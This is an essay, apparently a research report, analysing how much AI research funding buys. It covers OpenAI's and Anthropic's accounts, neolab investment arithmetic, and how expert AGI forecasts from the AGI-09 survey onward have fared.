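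Alpöge's proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several proof checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

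The proof took months of expert guidance. By contrast, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports, citing *Quanta*, that most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. The extra cost of those results was probably small, because OpenAI had already trained the model for other purposes. Charging Anthropic's whole budget to the Riemann hypothesis would also be misleading, because that budget paid for a system that writes millions of dollars' worth of software for customers every day, and the company would have spent nearly all of it even without the proof.

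Mathematicians can't yet use the proof in the ordinary way. Torres reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Alpöge published none of them. People will need years to extract the ideas, so much of the result's value is still to come and may depend on work that Anthropic doesn't pay for.

### Revenue against cost

OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was $13.1 billion, above its target of $10 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*). The company spent $7.5 billion providing its products, which left $5.6 billion towards the $19.2 billion it spent on research and development. It lost money because it was developing new models and spending heavily on sales.

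A fairer comparison would match income to earlier research. OpenAI spent $7.8 billion on research in 2024, and in 2025 it made 71 cents of gross profit for each of those dollars, before marketing costs. Some of that profit came from research done well before 2024. If the same products kept selling for several years, the 2024 research would more than pay for itself. But customers can switch to a rival's better model within days, so OpenAI has to keep developing new models to keep its revenue.

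Anthropic is closer to recovering its costs. Its operations brought in $3.9 billion more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. From the start of 2024 to the middle of 2026, its revenue covered nearly two thirds of its costs. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion, so it has used only about $10 billion of its investors' money. That is little for a programme that now has one of the two best models in the world.

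Anthropic's revenue grew more slowly in the third quarter, rising 45% from the previous quarter to $16.8 billion. Mowshowitz blames the slowdown partly on unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI's Astra, though he allows that the time of year may also have mattered. If he is right about the models, falling behind for a few months is enough to slow a company's revenue growth.

Anthropic's largest costs are also still to come. The draft prospectus listed at least $518 billion of infrastructure spending over a decade, and Anthropic must pay about 80% of it even if it cancels or uses less. Mowshowitz put the commitments at roughly $800 billion in October, about twelve years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) offers 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each. This sale, which Anthropic planned in November, would raise $56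 billion to $63 billion, less than a tenth of the commitments. Anthropic's investors have seen good results from a small net outlay, but they are now committed to a far larger one with unknown results.

### Why the accounts don't give a return per dollar

At 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, OpenAI's research budget comes to about $560 million a point in 2024 and $1.4 billion in 2025. This does not show that its research became 2.5 times less productive, because the 14 points are the yearly gain in the best model from any company and so include competitors' progress. The calculation also assumes that every point is equally valuable, although the last few may have made the difference between a program that helps a mathematician and one that proves theorems.

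Suppose someone tries to divide the progress among its causes instead. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, in which a threefold gain in efficiency is worth seven points, 14 points correspond to a ninefold rise in effective compute. OpenAI's research spending rose 2.5-fold from 2024 to 2025, and a dollar bought perhaps 1.3 times as much computing power. Together these account for a 3.2-fold rise, which leaves a factor of 2.8 for better methods and data:

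2.5 × 1.3 × 2.8 ≈ 9

This arithmetic doesn't isolate the effect of money. OpenAI's researchers used the extra chips to find some of the better methods, so part of the 2.8 is due to spending. Other methods came from competitors and universities and would have appeared anyway.

More research spending doesn't imply a larger training run. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, while its research compute budget rose from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. OpenAI had found that it could get more from additional post-training, and it chose not to wait until it could do this at the largest scale. The budget, the training method and how OpenAI divided its compute all changed at once, so we can't separate their effects from this one case.

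There is also no baseline for what would have happened without OpenAI. Google researchers invented the transformer, and Google had capable language models before ChatGPT but released little, so it might have built much the same systems a few years later. But OpenAI's success made Google and others spend far more, so some of their progress should count towards OpenAI's return.

Occasionally two companies reach the same goal, which hints at the baseline. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. According to Williams (2026), *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution on November 20. If they would have found it without OpenAI's example, OpenAI brought that milestone forward by only about two months. The true figure could be larger, because knowing that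 a problem has a solution makes it easier to justify working on it. No rival has announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so the baseline for that result could be anything from months to decades.

### Big budgets and cheap followers

Comparing companies ought to help, since some have spent far more than others for similar or worse results. Meta is the most striking case. After its Llama 4 models disappointed developers in April 2025, it paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI. It also hired Scale's chief executive to lead a new superintelligence laboratory and reportedly offered some researchers pay packages worth more than $100 million. Meta's capital investment that year was about $72 billion, more than twice OpenAI's total costs, but OpenAI and Anthropic still had the best models in November 2026.

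Meta's record is some evidence that money can't quickly replace a team that has worked together for years. That evidence is imperfect because Meta also uses its chips to choose posts and advertisements for billions of people, and a laboratory founded in mid-2025 needed time to build anything. The hiring drive mostly moved researchers between AI companies, so it probably added little to the world's research.

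The Chinese companies seem to be evidence for the opposite conclusion. MiniMax spent $141 million on research compute in a year and Z.ai spent $216 million, while OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024. DeepSeek, another Chinese company, became famous for reporting that the final training run of its V3 model cost $5.6 million. Many people compared this figure with American companies' entire budgets, but DeepSeek had said it excluded earlier research and experiments. If the final run took the same share of research compute as final runs did at OpenAI or MiniMax, the full compute cost would be $25 million to $58 million, plus salaries. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) made a similar correction for American models by counting staff and experiments as well as chips and electricity.

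These budgets are still small, plausibly because, as Denain and Wu argue, a follower can skip many of the experiments that a leader has to pay for. Followers learn which methods work from publications and rumours, and even the release of a successful model helps them decide where to concentrate their efforts. They can also use distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Anthropic says that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose.

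If followers save on experiments, final training runs should take up a larger share of their research compute than of leaders'. MiniMax fits this prediction, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's high share also depends heavily on one video model, whose cost Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. Without that model, the share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu rightly call the evidence inconclusive. The distillation campaign is better evidence that MiniMax benefited from Anthropic's spending, though it doesn't show by how much.

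Forecasters can't tell from a follower's costs what progress would cost without a leader. If Anthropic and OpenAI stopped their research, MiniMax could not keep improving at its present pace for $141 million a year unless it could make the same discoveries far more cheaply than they do, and nothing in its accounts suggests that it could.

### How long a lead lasts

Gains at the frontier spread quickly. Epoch AI studied open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, particularly those that can run on a personal computer. It concluded in 2025 that new frontier abilities are likely to be widely available in less than a year. Amodei's estimate that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models fits this fairly well.

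A company that spends billions of dollars on a new ability can expect to have it to itself for less than a year. The true lead may be a little longer, because laboratories do not release some of their strongest models and developers of open models may tune their models more directly to the benchmarks.

Fast copying lowers the return to the company that funded the research, but it benefits users, who get similar abilities at a lower price, and other researchers, who can build on them. The company can still profit if it keeps producing better models, or if customers stay for its security, support and connections to their other software. But investors probably won't recover research costs by charging high prices for one great model.

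A state would see the same numbers differently. If it only wants AGI to exist sooner, it loses nothing when other countries copy its laboratory. If it wants a military advantage, a lead of less than a year is a poor return on hundreds of billions of dollars, unless the most important results come within that time or the state can keep its methods secret.

### Paying for a new idea

Some investors think the large companies are all making the same mistake, so they fund neolabs, recent AI companies that do research before they have a product or revenue. *AI lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes Flapping Airplanes, a neolab founded in late 2025 that wants to train AI with much less data and computing power. The company raised $180 million in January 2026 and $1 billion in October. Its valuation has quadrupled since January, though it has no product.

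If the company develops a method that learns from far less data, it will have answered one of the main complaints about today's models. In the meantime it is rewriting the software that runs Nvidia's chips. Asher Spector, one of its founders, says that getting 10% more out of each chip would be "tremendously economically valuable". With that gain, OpenAI could do the work it plans for 2026 with 9% fewer chips, saving about $4.5 billion of its $50 billion compute bill. The company could therefore make a lot of money from this software without getting any closer to AGI.

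Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 with superintelligence as its only intended product. By April 2025 it had raised about $3 billion at a valuation of $32 billion. It had no product by then, and its founders had chosen not to sell anything before building superintelligence. That choice protects researchers from the pressure for demonstrations that damaged Strategic Computing, but it also leaves investors without the most obvious sign of whether the research is working.

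Yann LeCun's company, AMI Labs, raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to develop world models. Mirendil raised $200 million in June, and Flourish was reportedly seeking about $500 million for brain-inspired AI that uses less energy. Discovery Loop's seed round was $1.2 billion, more than six times the size of Flapping Airplanes' seed round. This funding reflects investors' hopes, but it is very weak evidence that any of these ideas will work, because the companies have yet to show a general model that competes with the leading ones.

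An investor can think a neolab will probably fail and still be right to fund it. Suppose a fund pays $1 billion for a sixth of a company worth $6 billion, and later investors' shares reduce its stake to a twelfth. The company has a 10% chance of being worth $300 billion in eight years and a 90% chance of being worth nothing:

expected value = 0.1 × $300 billion ÷ 12 = $2.5 billion

The fund's expected return is 2.5 times its money over eight years, or about 12% a year, but it has a 90% chance of losing everything. It would break even on average if a successful company were worth $120 billion, about a seventh of the $852 billion at which OpenAI raised money earlier in 2026. The result depends just as heavily on the 10% chance of success, which is a guess. If the true chance is 4%, the fund only breaks even on average.

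Past winners make such guesses look safer than they are. The University of Michigan turned a $20 million investment in OpenAI into $2 billion, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street*. A hundredfold gain would cover 99 total losses of the same size. But reporters have little reason to write about universities that put $20 million into AI companies that failed.

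Investors can improve the odds by paying in stages. Imagine a neolab that needs $180 million for early experiments and another $1 billion to finish the work. There is a 30% chance that the experiments go well, after which the project has a one in three chance of success. If they go badly, it has none. Paying everything at the start costs $1.18 billion for a 10% chance of success. An investor who pays the second part only after good results spends an average of $480 million for the same chance:

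$180 million + 0.3 × $1,000 million = $480 million

Funding a programme in stages helps only if the early results are informative. Flapping Airplanes' investors valued the company four times as highly in October as in January, so they had evidently become more confident, but the reason may have been general enthusiasm for neolabs. A very large first round also loses much of the advantage of staging, unless the investors pay in instalments. Good early results raise the price of the next round, so some of the benefit goes to whoever invested first.

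Large technology companies also have reason to buy small stakes in neolabs as cheap insurance. Nvidia and Alphabet's venture fund both own shares in Flapping Airplanes, which hopes to make AI need fewer chips and less data. If it succeeds, the enormous data centres that others have built could lose value. An investor with most of its money in today's methods might sensibly accept a below-market expected return from a neolab in exchange for protection against that loss.

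The case for funding many neolabs at once is that only one has to succeed. If ten each have an independent 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. But their chances aren't independent, because most can succeed only if today's methods run into trouble, or at least remain very expensive. If OpenAI and Anthropic keep improving at their recent pace, all ten could fail together, including those whose ideas would eventually have worked.

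## What experts expect funding to achieve, and how their forecasts have fared

Investors in neolabs are betting that funding can produce an idea that AGI research still lacks, which most AGI specialists doubted in 2009. At AGI-09, a conference in Washington that March, 21 attendees said when they expected AI to reach several milestones, and how those dates would change if AGI research received massive funding. Few surveys have included such a direct question about the effect of money.

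### The AGI-09 survey

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) summarised the results for a magazine, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) presented the study in a journal. Ben Goertzel, who co-wrote both, was trying to raise money for his own AGI project. The milestones were passing a Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grader, doing Nobel-quality science and going beyond human intelligence.

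AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a review by a group that studies AI forecasts, gives the median dates for a Turing test. They were 2020 for a 10% chance of a machine passing, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. With the extra money, the predictions changed by only a few years. Individual views varied widely. Elhefnawy (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, counts fifteen participants who expected a computer to pass by the 2040s, but notes that a significant share answered "never" to some questions, especially the one about superhuman intelligence. Seven expected Nobel-quality work within 20 years, according to destinyland, in *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?*

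The hypothetical sum in the survey was almost certainly $100 billion a year. Goertzel and colleagues, who ran the survey, wrote "$100 billion/year", although AI Impacts gives the sum as $100 billion without mentioning a period. An annual $100 billion is 20,000 times what Goertzel wanted each year for his own team. Because of a misprint, some participants saw $1 billion instead.

The misprint matters less than the hundredfold difference between $1 billion and $100 billion suggests. If the world was spending $100 million a year on AGI research in 2009, $1 billion would have been a tenfold rise and $100 billion a thousandfold rise. If returns are logarithmic, the larger sum should have moved the dates about three times as far as the smaller one. Pooling the answers still understates what the participants expected from $100 billion.

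Even so, a few years is a very small effect. The median date for the Turing test was 31 years away. If "a few" means four, a thousandfold rise in spending would have cut the wait to 27 years. Assuming that research effort would otherwise have stayed constant, the idea production function then gives

1,000^λ = 31 / 27, so λ ≈ 0.02

At that value, research effort has almost no influence on the pace of progress. With λ at 0.5, the same money would have cut the wait to about a year, which is just as hard to believe. The equation isn't reliable for such large increases, but the participants evidently thought that something other than money determined the pace. The method may also have reduced the effect, because the same people gave dates with and without the funding, and people who have just named a year tend to stay close to it.

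### Why they expected so little

Many participants thought AGI needed theoretical breakthroughs, which a few dedicated researchers could make without massive funding. The transformer fits this view fairly well, since eight people working at Google published it in 2017. Chinchilla scaling fits it less well, because working it out took hundreds of training runs.

Another participant argued that people would have to build AGI with tools made using earlier tools, and that even a crash project would have to wait for these to mature. The price of computing is one way to check this. If a dollar buys 30% more computing power each year, as Berg and Ho assumed for the late 2020s, then in 2009 it bought about one sixty-seventh of what it bought in 2025. At 2009 prices, GPT-4.5's final training run would have cost $9 billion to $80 billion, based on Epoch AI's estimate. A programme with $100 billion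 a year could have afforded that, if chipmakers had been able to fill the order. But its researchers wouldn't have known what to train, because the transformer didn't appear until 2017. More money might have produced it sooner, though nobody knows by how much.

Several participants thought massive funding would slow research down, because "many scholars would focus on making money and administration". Another expected it to corrupt the field and suppress dissent in the long run. Researchers' pay did rise enormously in the 2020s, but there is no sign that this slowed the field as a whole. The best models have improved faster since 2024 than before. Dissenters have also received funding in the boom, including Yann LeCun, whose company raised 40 times the five-year budget Goertzel was hoping for.

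The participants' spending advice has mostly proved sound. Several wanted modest grants for many groups with different approaches, rather than a "Manhattan Project" following one, and they cited Japan's Fifth Generation project as a warning. Spreading the money made sense because the participants themselves didn't agree on an approach. Probability theory had the most support among the specific techniques in the survey, and a strong majority wanted to combine many methods. A large project planned by this group would probably not have funded only neural networks. Three people at the University of Toronto built AlexNet, which converted much of the field to neural networks in 2012, and they trained it on two graphics cards made for video games. But the advice fits later progress less well, because a handful of companies made the best language models by spending billions on one broad approach.

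Goertzel and colleagues thought this scepticism about funding was very likely sincere, because the participants would benefit most from more money. This argument is only partly convincing, because the money from a $100 billion programme might have gone mainly to large companies and famous universities, whereas modest grants for many approaches would have suited small groups like those at the conference. Eleven of the 21 participants were academics, including six doctoral students. Three led research at independent AI organisations, three led research at information technology organisations, and two were researchers at major corporations. The others were an administrator at a non-profit organisation and a software patent attorney.

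AI Impacts points out that people who attend an AGI conference are probably unusually optimistic about when AGI will arrive, though not necessarily about what funding can achieve. Most of them worked in a neglected field with small budgets, and may have had trouble imagining what a large budget could do. Few people had trained AI on expensive computers in 2009, so choosing better experts might not have helped much.

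### What happened to the Turing test forecast

In March 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported an experiment in which interrogators typed messages to a person and a machine for five minutes and then decided which was the person. When the machine was GPT-4.5, they judged it to be the person 73% of the time. GPT-4.5 therefore easily met Turing's standard, 15 years before the median date in the AGI-09 survey.

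The participants may have had a harder test in mind. When some asked which version to consider, the organisers encouraged them to think of an hour-long one, because chatbots might find ways to cheat in a five-minute test. GPT-4.5 also did well only when Jones and Bergen told it to play a particular kind of person. Without those instructions, interrogators judged it to be the human only 36% of the time. One AGI-09 participant had anticipated this, arguing that the test would be harder than Nobel-quality science because the machine would also have "to fake a lot of human idiosyncrasies". Another expected that better language processing would let a program pass a third-grade exam before any machine was as intelligent as a third-grader, which describes early language models fairly well.

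Even if GPT-4.5 passed, the date does not clearly test the participants' forecasts about funding. They gave one set of dates assuming existing funding and another assuming $100 billion a year, but actual funding matched neither. Spending on AGI stayed low for years and then rose steeply, though even in 2024 OpenAI's costs were only an eighth of that $100 billion. The rise was also partly a result of progress, which attracted some of the money.

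A rough way to estimate how much the money helped is to calculate how long a developer with a hundredth of what OpenAI spent on GPT-4.5's final training run would have to wait to match it. The developer could do so once a dollar bought a hundred times as much effective compute. If each year methods become three times as efficient and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing power, that takes a little over three years, which is close to what the AGI-09 participants expected. But well-funded companies discovered some of the better methods, so the wait could have been longer without their funding. If only chips had improved, it would have been almost 18 years. The true delay is probably between these two figures, and the difference in funding here is much smaller than the one in the survey.

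### Later surveys

Later surveys have been much larger, but most ask when AI will reach a milestone, not what more money would change. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports two AI Impacts surveys of researchers who had published at leading conferences. The 2023 survey had 2,778 participants. It counted a task as feasible if "one of the best resourced labs" could get AI to do it in less than a year, even if the lab would choose not to. This sensibly separates technical ability from business decisions, but it doesn't specify how much money the best resourced lab will have. Two people who agree about everything technical may give different dates because one expects that lab to have $1 billion and the other expects $50 billion.

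The wording of a question can also change forecasts more than the AGI-09 participants expected $100 billion a year to change the arrival date. In its 2023 survey, AI Impacts asked half the participants how likely a milestone was to be feasible by certain years, and asked the other half when its probability would reach certain levels. The first group's answers implied an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 34 years, while the second group's implied an even chance within 17. The AGI-09 survey used the second kind of question, which tends to produce earlier dates. Its estimate of the effect of funding is less vulnerable, since the wording would have moved a participant's dates with and without the funding in the same direction.

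Only 7.6% of these researchers said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than people. Their median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved by just one year between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then from 2060 to 2047 between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT came out between the last two surveys, and people probably revised their forecasts because they had seen what it could do. New theoretical insight is unlikely to explain the change.

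In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*). Ticong (2025), in *Billions of Dollars Down the Drain?*, takes this as a sign that companies may be wasting billions.

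That conclusion goes beyond what the respondents said, because a company can spend a large budget on looking for new approaches as well as on scaling up old ones. Also, 70% of the respondents opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place.

What counts as a current approach is also unclear. More than 60% of the AAAI respondents thought that a system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, but there is no agreed way to measure how symbolic a system is. Some respondents would probably call a language model that writes and runs its own programs a scaled-up version of current methods, while others would call it a new approach. The 76% therefore includes people who expect quite different things.

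The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has run the most detailed survey so far. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the survey's method and first three waves. The institute regularly asks AI scientists, company staff, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of predicting world events) about the development and use of AI. Many of the questions can be checked against measurable outcomes within a few years, so panellists can learn fairly quickly if they were wrong, as few of the AGI-09 participants could.

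The Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 to its expert panel. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) points out that the panellists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario at the end of 2030, not how likely each scenario was. The institute reported the average estimates, 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow, as the chances of those scenarios, and this became one of its most widely reported results.

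Suppose one panellist thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone on the panel will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that nobody will. Another is certain that the evidence will be mixed and that 23% of the panel will choose "rapid". Both would answer 23%, even though the second sees no chance of a rapid scenario that most people would recognise. The criticism that these figures are not probabilities is therefore correct, and the person who had presented them that way on a discussion forum apologised for the mistake.

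The same critic objects that three scenarios are too few, because even the slow one describes quite capable AI and someone who expects less has no option to choose. This could have pushed the answers towards faster progress. This problem is less serious than the mistake about probabilities, because a sceptic could still give the slow scenario nearly all the weight, and the average panellist gave it only 28%.

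Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* covers the panel's eighth wave, from April and May 2026. Both experts and superforecasters expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. Revising their forecasts was a sensible response to the evidence, but it also means that their earlier forecasts were too low, judged by their later ones.

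### Track records

People who predicted AGI before 2009 did badly, although most of their dates had not yet arrived when critics first examined them. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala studied 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. The experts' dates looked much like everyone else's. More than a third of the predictions put it 15 to 25 years away regardless of when they were made, so they contain little information about when it will happen.

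Muehlhauser found that a similar collection of forecasts was much less varied than its size suggested, because about 70% of them came from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people one blogger interviewed in 2011 and 2012. He also concluded that overoptimism about human-level AI was worst between 1956 and 1973, and that the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial expert systems. We therefore shouldn't treat the record as seventy years of repeated failure by the same kind of expert.

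Forecasts of narrower milestones have done better. In 2016, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would be able to do 32 specific tasks. About six years later, Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* judged that they had got the overall pace "just right". Yet Planned Obsolescence reports that most experts were surprised by the progress of language models in 2022 and 2023. Both can be true, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average. For example, AI could write school essays by then but still couldn't fold laundry. The average is therefore little reassurance to a funder who cares mainly about language and reasoning.

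Since 2025, most forecasting errors have been underestimates of AI progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while AI experts underestimated it by less. Only AI company leaders were usually too optimistic, and Todd thinks anyone who read their "six months" as six to eighteen months would have done well.

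| What people forecast | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems | Todd: 32% by end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
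| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the panel's median expert expected a score of 14% in 2026 on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro. The best model had passed 14% before the year began.

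Todd attributes his errors to two mistakes. He wasn't sure whether the faster progress that began in 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly benchmark scores rise once models start to get some answers right. On the usual S-shaped curve, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who expects scores to rise by the same number of percentage points each year will therefore predict scores that are far too low in the middle of the curve.

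Forecasts were furthest off in mathematics. In December 2024 AI Impacts surveyed more than a thousand AI researchers, and Todd reports that their median date for AI solving a long-standing open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI released its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, about 28 years before that date. Todd had given such a result a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was among the few who had predicted such a result, in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called his prediction "pure fantasy". The 2023 respondents had also expected AI to write a bestselling novel about twenty years before it could prove publishable theorems.

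These results are strong evidence that forecasters underestimated recent progress on tasks a computer can check. They are weaker evidence about forecasting in general, because the errors aren't independent. A forecaster who missed the faster trend would have guessed too low on almost every benchmark. Forecasters did better on the economy, where Todd and most others correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment so far.

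Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* is more favourable to forecasters. It scores a survey run by the website AI Digest and finds that the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks, though too low on Cybench, a test of hacking skill. The respondents were forecasting only a year ahead and many probably follow AI closely, so their success suggests that informed people could predict the trend fairly well over short periods. Todd's misses are a better guide to the likely errors in the much longer forecasts that a funder needs to plan an eight-year programme.

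Company leaders' good record is harder to interpret. They see unreleased models and know their own budgets, which gives them an advantage in forecasting. They also benefit when investors believe them, and would have made optimistic forecasts in a slow period too. Eighteen months of fast progress can't show whether they are good forecasters or just happened to be optimistic at the right time.

### The effect of money or the amount

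A forecaster who gives a date for AGI without mentioning money is making a forecast about money anyway:

expected date = sum over funding levels of P(level) × expected date at that level

A forecast date can be wrong because the forecaster misjudged how much funding would arrive or what it would achieve. The AGI-09 survey separates these errors because it specified the amount of funding. Suppose a participant expected a machine to pass the Turing test in 2040 at existing funding and in 2036 with $100 billion a year. Correcting a wrong guess about funding could move that participant's date by at most four years. If GPT-4.5 passed in 2025, another eleven years of error remain. The participant underestimated either how fast AI would progress at any budget or how much the extra money would achieve.

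The evidence since then partly supports each view. AlexNet and the transformer were cheap compared with what followed, and they would have made 2040 look too late even without the later spending. But nobody could have trained GPT-4.5 on the budgets of 2009. The participants gave a single answer about money, though its usefulness changed greatly over the period they were forecasting. A few years may have been a fair estimate for $100 billion spent in 2010, when no one knew what to build with it. It would be much less plausible for the same sum spent after 2017, once researchers had a method that kept improving as they scaled it up.

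More recent forecasters also misjudged the amount of money, but those errors don't always explain their errors about progress. The superforecasters expected too little revenue and too little progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast progress, gave the largest AI company annualised revenue of $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic's was around $65 billion. Yet Todd reports that events have moved only 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 now looks too high, while his forecasts for mathematics and programming were far too low. Revenue isn't the same as research spending, but it helps to pay for research and attract investors. If misjudging the money were the main problem, forecasters who expected too much revenue should also have expected too much progress.
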